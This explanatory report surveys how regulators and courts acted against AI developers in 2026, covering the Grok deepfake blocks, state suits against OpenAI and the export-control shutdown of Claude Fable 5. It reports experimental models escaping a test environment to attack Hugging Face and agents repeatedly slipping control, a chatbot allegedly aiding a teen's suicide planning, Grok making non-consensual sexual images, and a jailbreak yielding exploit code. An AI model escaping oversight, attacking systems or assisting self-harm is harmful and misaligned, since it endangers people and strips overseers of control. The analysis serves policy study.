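Malaysia followed a day later. Its communications regulator had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, TechNode Global (2026) reports. The companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images, according to Michigan Public, and the regulator then restricted access to Grok until better safeguards were in place. The Philippines also blocked Grok.

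All three countries soon restored access to Grok. xAI told the Philippines that it would adapt Grok to the local market and exclude all pornographic content, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026). Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after a meeting at which officials sought clarification and commitments from X, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia restored access on 1 February in return for a written commitment. The Independent's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision* reports that its officials said they would test the company's measures themselves and could suspend Grok again.

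Elsewhere, authorities opened investigations and Grok stayed online. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain what it was doing to protect users. It opened a formal case on 12 January. According to Mann (2026), *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, Ofcom must send X its provisional findings and consider the reply before it can find a breach. If it finds one, it can require specific changes and fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Only a court can order internet providers to block the site, and only where that is proportionate to prevent significant harm.

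The European Commission told X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation concerns whether X did this before adding Grok's features, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated child abuse material a "low risk item".

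California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January. Two days later he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images, and gave the company five days to show what steps it had taken. The letter had no legal force of its own, so if xAI had ignored it, Bonta would have had to go to court.

xAI made its main changes while all this was going on. On 9 January it limited image tools on X to paying subscribers, which might make abusers easier to trace but would not stop them. Within a week it said it had blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. The changes did not work completely. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said that the subjects had not consented, as *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions*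 (2026) notes. The blocks, the investigations and the public anger all came within the same fortnight, so there is no good way to tell which of them moved the company.

The formal cases are much slower. In October 2026 Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had met its duties towards people in the UK. It had not yet sent X any provisional findings. During the investigation, Ofcom had found that some accounts without age checks could still see pornography on X, and X had closed the gap. In early December the Commission had still not decided its case.

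### Blocks, conditions and deletion

A national block doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, because the government gives its orders to internet providers instead of the company. This makes it one of the few measures a country can use against a foreign developer that won't respond. But it also cuts off every lawful user, and anyone with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country, can get around it. It also doesn't stop people abroad from making and sharing pictures of victims.

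Conditions for return do more to change the system, provided somebody can check them. The Garante's list was good in this respect because anyone could see whether the notice was on OpenAI's website and whether the age question appeared. Malaysia lifted its block after X confirmed that the safeguards were in place, but outsiders would have had to test Grok with many prompts to find out whether they worked. Indonesia's plan to run its own tests was better. In all three countries, the authority that imposed the stop also decided when the company had done enough. That matters little when a stop lasts two or three weeks, but a lot when it lasts much longer, as with DeepSeek.

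Deleting a model prevents that copy from causing harm again. Deletion makes sense when the model's value comes from the developer's wrongdoing, as with software built on photographs obtained under false pretences. It is a poor remedy in Grok's case because the harm came from one use of a general system, and a working filter would prevent most of that harm while keeping Grok available for other uses.

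### The wrong law for the harm

Critics usually complain that the privacy and consumer laws behind these orders punish the wrong conduct. The Garante stopped ChatGPT over a missing notice, a missing legal basis, false statements about people and a missing age check. A model trained entirely on licensed text, with an excellent privacy notice, could still help someone break into a hospital's computers, and none of the Garante's grounds would cover that.

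When a regulator uses a law to stop a system, that law also limits the conditions the regulator can set for lifting the stop. The Garante had objected that ChatGPT made up facts about people, but its conditions required only a way for people to have those falsehoods corrected or erased once they had found them.

Older laws also leave gaps. Ofcom could investigate the images people shared on X, but it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users can come across each other's content. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, restricted the separate app after Ofcom asked it to, but Ofcom did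 not order the change.

Regulators can reply that they used the law they had. The EU's own ban on AI tools that undress people, part of its AI Act, applied only from 2 December 2026, almost 11 months after Indonesia blocked Grok. Vergnolle even doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. The regulators' reply is convincing for Grok, because online safety law was aimed at the kind of images people complained about. It is also convincing for Replika, because the Garante was worried about children and the app had no age check.

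It is weaker for ChatGPT, though older laws have a practical advantage there. An official can confirm in minutes that a website has no privacy notice, while nobody can say with much confidence how likely a chatbot is to cause serious harm. But a breach this easy to prove could become a pretext, because an official who dislikes a company can nearly always find a fault in its paperwork.

A short stop on such grounds seems acceptable if the company can end it by fixing the fault, as OpenAI did. Regulators should order deletion only if the breach concerns how the company built the model or what the model did to people, as in the Everalbum and Rite Aid cases. A missing privacy notice would not justify deleting ChatGPT, and the Garante never sought that.

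## State attorneys general and OpenAI

Each US state has an attorney general, its chief lawyer, who can take a company to court without waiting for a federal agency. Bonta, who sent xAI the demand letter about Grok, is California's attorney general. Attorneys general have used two of their powers against OpenAI, the power to sue on behalf of their state's residents and the power to supervise charities.

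The US Supreme Court held in 1982 that a state suing for its residents as *parens patriae* must have an interest of its own, such as the health of a substantial part of its population, and cannot sue only on behalf of a few injured people. Attorneys general often rely on consumer protection laws that authorise them to sue in the public interest. Either way, they have to persuade a judge to issue an order, whereas Italy's Garante can issue one itself.

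State attorneys general oversee charities because a charity has no shareholders to complain when its directors stray from its purpose. The attorney general acts for the people the charity is meant to benefit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to benefit everyone. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore represents "all of humanity" in dealing with OpenAI. California also has authority, because its charity law covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there.

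### The 2025 conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, and to end the nonprofit's control over it. Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California were already reviewing its plans. After they pressed the company, it agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in charge. That September they warned OpenAI of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, according to the Associated Press article *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). In late October both agreed, on conditions, not to oppose the revised plan.

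The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's board also keeps its Safety and Security Committee. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director of the company. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

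That last condition gives the committee a lot of discretion, because the committee does not have to show that the danger has reached any particular level. But its members are directors of the organisation they oversee. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

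### What the states can enforce

OpenAI made its promises to California in a signed memorandum with the California Attorney General's Office (2025). OpenAI must give the office 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a move out of California. Senior executives must be available to meet the office every quarter. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both consent in writing.

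These terms let Bonta defend the committee's existence but not make its decisions. If OpenAI abolished the committee's power to halt releases, he could go to court. If the committee examined a dangerous model and approved it, he would probably have to prove that the directors had breached their duties to the charity, which is much harder because courts usually give directors wide latitude. The memorandum is also ambiguous about whether OpenAI can change the committee's authority. OpenAI promises that the committee will keep its authority to halt releases, but also promises advance notice of "any material changes" to that authority, which suggests it expects to be able to make some.

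There is no public sign that the committee has halted a release since then or that either state has gone to court over the conditions, but the committee could have delayed a model without announcing it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, but its spokesman presented that as the company's own decision. That May, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged Bonta to revisit the deal, as the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes. The coalition said that evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission.

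In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation and sued on 16 November. He used the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of his powers over charities, though he named the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, as a defendant. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off models in testing, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators the details.

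Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled yet. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

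Bonta's choice of a nuisance claim over a charity claim makes sense. The committee can halt releases, but OpenAI had not released these models. A nuisance claim lets him ask directly for safer testing, whereas a charity claim would have mostly concerned whether the directors had done their jobs. Still, the committee is also supposed to oversee safety during development, so the attack suggests that an internal committee is not enough.

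### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, became the first to sue OpenAI on behalf of a state's residents. He also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

Records of conversations support some of the alleged harms. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in 2025 after long exchanges in which, Florida alleges, ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from leaving a sign that someone might have noticed. Florida also says that the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University asked ChatGPT how his gun worked and when the student union was busiest. In response to the families suing over that attack, OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable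 when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT isn't legally a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

Other claims are weaker. Florida alleges that ChatGPT causes "cognitive decline" in teenagers, but it relies partly on brain recordings from a small study of adults writing essays. A judge could reject this claim without affecting the claims about suicide.

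In June Uthmeier asked the court for fairly modest changes, not for ChatGPT to be taken off the market. OpenAI would have to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting data from children under 13, let parents see that data and refuse its further use, and stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks.

Florida's attorney general asked for much more on 28 September, when he applied for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the orders he wants. They would bar OpenAI from developing any model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. OpenAI would also have to stop ChatGPT from drawing out conversations to keep users engaged, and stop claiming that it has human attributes.

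By then Altman had called for the AI industry to slow down. According to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, Uthmeier argued that the defendants had publicly endorsed an injunction and had asked the government "to tie them to the mast". The argument is clever but weak, because a company can want every laboratory to slow down together and still object to an order that binds it alone. OpenAI replied that it had already paused its most capable training and that it wanted policies covering the whole industry.

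The order on development would also reach far beyond Florida. A state suing for its residents can plausibly ask a judge to change what OpenAI offers them, but a ban on training would stop work in San Francisco and delay models for users in every other state. Most of Florida's claims concern how OpenAI designed and advertised ChatGPT, so it's hard to see how they would justify a training ban. Banning ChatGPT for Florida's minors would at least be limited to people Uthmeier represents. OpenAI can oppose the motion, and no ruling has been reported so far.

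### Other states, Character.AI and the results so far

On 14 October eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk. Oregon followed in November with a claim for at least $2 billion. The state says that until August 2026 a child over 13 could open an account without confirmation that a parent had agreed (Freedom Bunker, *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats*, 2026).

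Oregon also cites a test of ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18. Testers from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sent more than 200 messages that should have produced a crisis response, and a quarter of the replies did not even offer a hotline number. Such a test is more useful to a judge than a general claim that a chatbot is dangerous, because OpenAI's engineers can repeat it and a court could order the company to pass it.

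Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, faces similar claims. Families sued first, alleging that its chatbots had fostered emotional dependence, engaged in sexual role-play with minors and failed to respond when minors disclosed self-harm. Kentucky sued in January 2026, accusing the company of exposing children to sexual content and encouraging self-harm. By then Character.AI had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

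No court in these state cases has yet ordered a developer to change or withdraw a system. The nearest example is a private case from April 2026, in which a woman said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. Judge Harold Kahn, in San Francisco, ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing about three weeks later, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order only prevented it from restoring his access before the hearing.

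Companies have changed their products while the cases were pending, much as car makers recall cars before NHTSA orders them to. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. Linking a parent's account to a teenager's turns on stronger filters and disables some features. CHILD USA, a child protection group, points out that the controls work only if families opt in, and that teenagers can easily get around them.

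### Why states start with children

Child safety has united attorneys general from both parties. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies that chatbots engaging in romantic role-play with minors might break consumer protection laws. Florida's Republican government has continued its efforts to protect children even though President Trump wants light regulation of AI, according to *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times.

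The legal arguments are also simpler for children than for adults. An adult can say they chose to spend all night talking to a chatbot, but the law already treats a ten-year-old as unable to make that choice alone. The federal children's privacy law, which the FTC used against the diet app Kurbo, gives prosecutors a list of duties towards children under 13. Florida argues that breaking the federal law is an unfair practice under Florida law, so the state can use the list without bringing a federal claim. Bonta has no such list for the attack on Hugging Face, and has to persuade a judge that unsafe testing is a public nuisance.

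Requiring parental consent also lets a state restrict a company without overruling any family. Florida's June complaint leaves the decision about a young child's data to the child's parents. The September motion would instead bar every minor in the state from ChatGPT, including a 17-year-old whose parents approve of her using it for chemistry homework. The Massachusetts rule on street selling at issue in *Prince* was a similar blanket rule, but the state's legislature passed it, whereas Uthmeier is asking a single judge to impose his.

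Any rule for children also affects adults, because OpenAI has to work out who is a child. Richard Stevens, a lawyer writing in Mind Matters' *Florida Hails a Surveillance Regime to Corral Renegade AI*, objects that proving you are not a child means proving who you are. OpenAI already estimates ages from how people use ChatGPT, and an adult it mistakes for a minor has to send a selfie or an identity document to an outside company. Stevens overstates what Florida asked for in June, which was parental consent for data from under-13s, not an identity check for everyone. But his worry is reasonable, because OpenAI can't ask for a parent's consent unless it knows the user is a child.

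### Free speech and federal law

AI companies argue that a chatbot's replies are speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government restriction. Character.AI made this argument when a Florida mother sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground and allowed most of it to proceed. The ruling came early in the case, and the judge left room to revisit the question. The company later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

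Courts have ruled more often on laws that keep minors off websites and apps, and the outcomes have varied with how much each law restricts. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic sites to check ages. That December a federal judge blocked another Texas law, which would have required age checks and parental consent across app stores, and the state appealed the same day, according to The National Law Review.

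Courts have ruled both for and against Florida's ban on social media accounts for children under 14. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to enforce it against Snapchat because it was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). In October 2026 three appeal judges unanimously let the state enforce the law. They said it probably did not depend on what the speech was about and did not burden much more speech than necessary to protect minors from addiction. The law covers only platforms that children use heavily and that have particular addictive features, according to CBS News' *Appeals court lets Florida enforce social media ban for kids under 14*.

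That ruling only partly helps Florida against OpenAI. The demand that ChatGPT stop prolonging conversations is close to what the appeal judges accepted, since it concerns a feature that keeps people using the product. Barring minors altogether would also cut them off from help with algebra or a question about the Civil War, and no Florida statute defines which chatbots are addictive enough to justify that. An order against false safety claims should be the easiest to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

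Companies also argue that federal law overrides state law, which is called preemption. OpenAI had Florida's case moved to federal court, but in September 2026 a federal judge sent it back. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the judge found no "complete preemption", meaning that no federal law governs the subject so fully that it turns Florida's claims into federal ones. The ruling settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that the federal children's privacy law overrides the claims Florida has based on it. That argument may be hard to win, because the law overrides only inconsistent state rules and Florida is asking for the same parental consent that the federal law requires.

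In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of separate state rules on AI. A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so states have been free to keep suing. Congress could stop them by statute, and preemption is one of the issues in the FRONTIER Act. Until Congress does so, each state can ask its own courts for different changes to the same chatbot, and OpenAI might apply the strictest changes everywhere because that is simpler than running a version for each state.

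## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, invoked export controls in a letter to Anthropic, which switched off its two newest models for every customer in the world within five hours. Lutnick did not need a judge's approval, unlike state attorneys general, who must persuade a judge before a developer has to change anything. The US government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

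### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, who use it to find and repair software flaws.

Some officials had been uneasy about Anthropic for weeks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. But the government had also helped test Fable's safeguards, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the release,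 according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

That week researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable to get past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies had called officials by Friday morning.

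A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials telephoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat. They gave no details, and Anthropic kept the models running. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before sending either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

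The shutdown also affected the many businesses that had built Fable into their own software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to trace every sales platform and coding tool that might still be sending requests to the models. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

### How an export rule reached a chatbot

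The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, usually controls exports by publishing lists of items that need a licence, under regulations based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can also write privately to one company to tell it that a particular transaction now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter binds the company immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation. Rozenshtein notes that BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

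Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

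Both powers apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. If an engineer from Toronto reads the confidential designs of a controlled chip in an office in Texas, the law treats the designs as exported to Canada. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, but many of Anthropic's staff did.

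It is much less clear that someone who types a question into Fable receives any technology. The user gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 under which using software over the internet was not an export, and that all three were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. That is some evidence that legislators thought BIS lacked the power to control such access, though they also pass bills to confirm powers an agency already has.

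The Commerce Department could reply that access to a model leaks technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export rules already deal with a similar leak. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, so it would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

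Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop regulated hacking tools. This theory is more promising because a user does receive an answer. However, it would justify blocking only the dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. To defend a complete ban under this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

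The order was easier to justify for Anthropic employees who handle the weights, because they have the technology itself. But Rozenshtein notes that some of them may also have been the people best placed to fix the flaw.

Another problem is that the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it worldwide, including to Canadian accountants and British hospitals. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". That seems right about ordinary users, although no court has ruled on it.

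### Whether Anthropic refused

The government's case for acting so abruptly depends on Anthropic having refused a milder step. David Sacks said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had done so. Sacks wrote the next day that the administration had issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, saying it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and then put its consumer product ahead of safety.

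In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

The two sides also disagreed about their telephone calls. A senior official told reporters that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

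The two accounts agree on the main facts more than they seem to. In both, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and kept Fable running in the meantime. Officials called that a refusal. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access "rather than dismissing as isolated" what Amazon had found.

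Ninety minutes is too short to repair a safeguard, and a developer can do little in that time if nobody explains what is broken. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so Anthropic probably had a good idea of what the officials meant. It could have paused Fable over the weekend while it checked. It would have lost some revenue and set an awkward precedent, because every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks and the government could have asked for the same again.

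The White House may have issued the order partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report cited by Tom's Hardware. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. If the report is true, the suspicion fits the military-intelligence ground in Lutnick's letter much better than Amazon's finding does, and Anthropic had no chance to answer it before the order.

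### What the tests found

Anthropic published its own account of the jailbreak on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes:

| Task from Amazon's report | Models that could also do it |
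|---|---|
| Find the same vulnerabilities | Many weaker ones, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Write the one demonstration of an exploit | All those tested, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, and Claude's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to 4.8 |

Kimi K2.7 is the most relevant entry because its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese. If Chinese intelligence officers could already get these results from a Chinese model, barring them from Fable would not have prevented that.

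Anthropic ran these tests itself and had much to gain from the result, but others can repeat them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and reached a similar view. She told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

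The tests compared what Amazon got out of Fable with what other models could do. They did not show what a more patient user could get out of Fable with the same technique, which may have been what worried the government. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and the government has not published any evidence to the contrary. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

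According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both Fable's original safeguards and its current ones, and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. If the government's own testers thought well of the original safeguards, the case for an emergency stop was weaker than officials suggested at the time.

Anthropic changed the safeguards anyway. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones, and it says this stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. As with Fable's other filters, the system sends blocked requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for these extra false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether the change was worthwhile. The gain in safety was probably small, since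 many weaker models could already do what the classifier now blocks.

### From partial clearance to release

By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. Officials were reportedly asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which most specialists think is impossible for any current model. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Senior executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, then took over, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

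On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees. The list included federal agencies and American companies. Lutnick said he had evaluated the "diversion risks" (the chance that the model would end up in the wrong hands) and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline, although it had more safeguards than Mythos. Anyone could sign up for Fable, whereas the users of Mythos were organisations the government had approved.

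Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide on 1 July. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

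Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further. The company says it will give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, and assign staff to work beside the testers. It also says it will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, share misuse reports with them before publication, and set aside computing power for government research.

Few of these promises have much to do with the flaw Amazon found. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had made early testing voluntary and, as Insurance Journal points out, had disclaimed any intent to create a licensing regime. Four weeks later, one of the leading developers had committed to early testing, after spending most of that time with its best product switched off. Anthropic had already been working with government testers and says it supports mandatory rules, so it might have agreed to much of this anyway,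 but it could not bargain freely under that pressure.

### The limit on GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that two days later, at the government's request, OpenAI released it only as a preview for about 20 organisations the government had approved. The wider release came in July.

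OpenAI described the step as voluntary and temporary and, according to Fortune (2026), said that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default". A source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic took Fable down, so the order did not start those talks. But the order showed what could happen to a company that refused. When a House committee member asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

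### Who decided, and who could check

Lutnick signed the letter alone. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter needs no such review. So the government had to consult fewer departments to withdraw a model worldwide than it would have to license one export to one buyer. White House and Treasury officials took part in the calls to Anthropic, but nothing required them to check the Commerce Department's reasoning.

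The legal test was an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence agencies would get the model. The regulation does not say how likely or how harmful that outcome must be for the risk to be unacceptable. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis of his finding and the technical evaluations behind it, and whether he had judged other models by the same standard. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) contains 12 questions, several of which a company would want answered before it received an order like this one.

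Anthropic's hearing consisted of telephone calls on a Friday afternoon, during which it had to guess at the evidence. Serious discussions began only after the models were offline, and then took place almost daily. Lutnick set no end date for the restrictions. Officials told Anthropic they would lift them once it had dealt with their concerns, but they published no list of what it had to do. Italy's Garante also stopped a chatbot before hearing from its developer, OpenAI, but it gave the company nine written conditions. An English court's emergency protection order expires after at most 15 days, including its one permitted extension.

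The reviewer was the Commerce Department itself. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the general statute on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger mostly has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution. Anthropic didn't sue. It was preparing to go public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that open hostility with the administration could have hindered that.

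Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. It dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge has therefore decided whether using a chatbot can be an export, and BIS can treat it as one again.

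### The critics and the government's defence

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* mainly objects that American developers can lose their flagship products under criteria that nobody outside the government has seen. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they fell short of the bar set by Mythos. That gives companies some standard, but they cannot plan around it because the bar is another company's product and only officials can say who has reached it.

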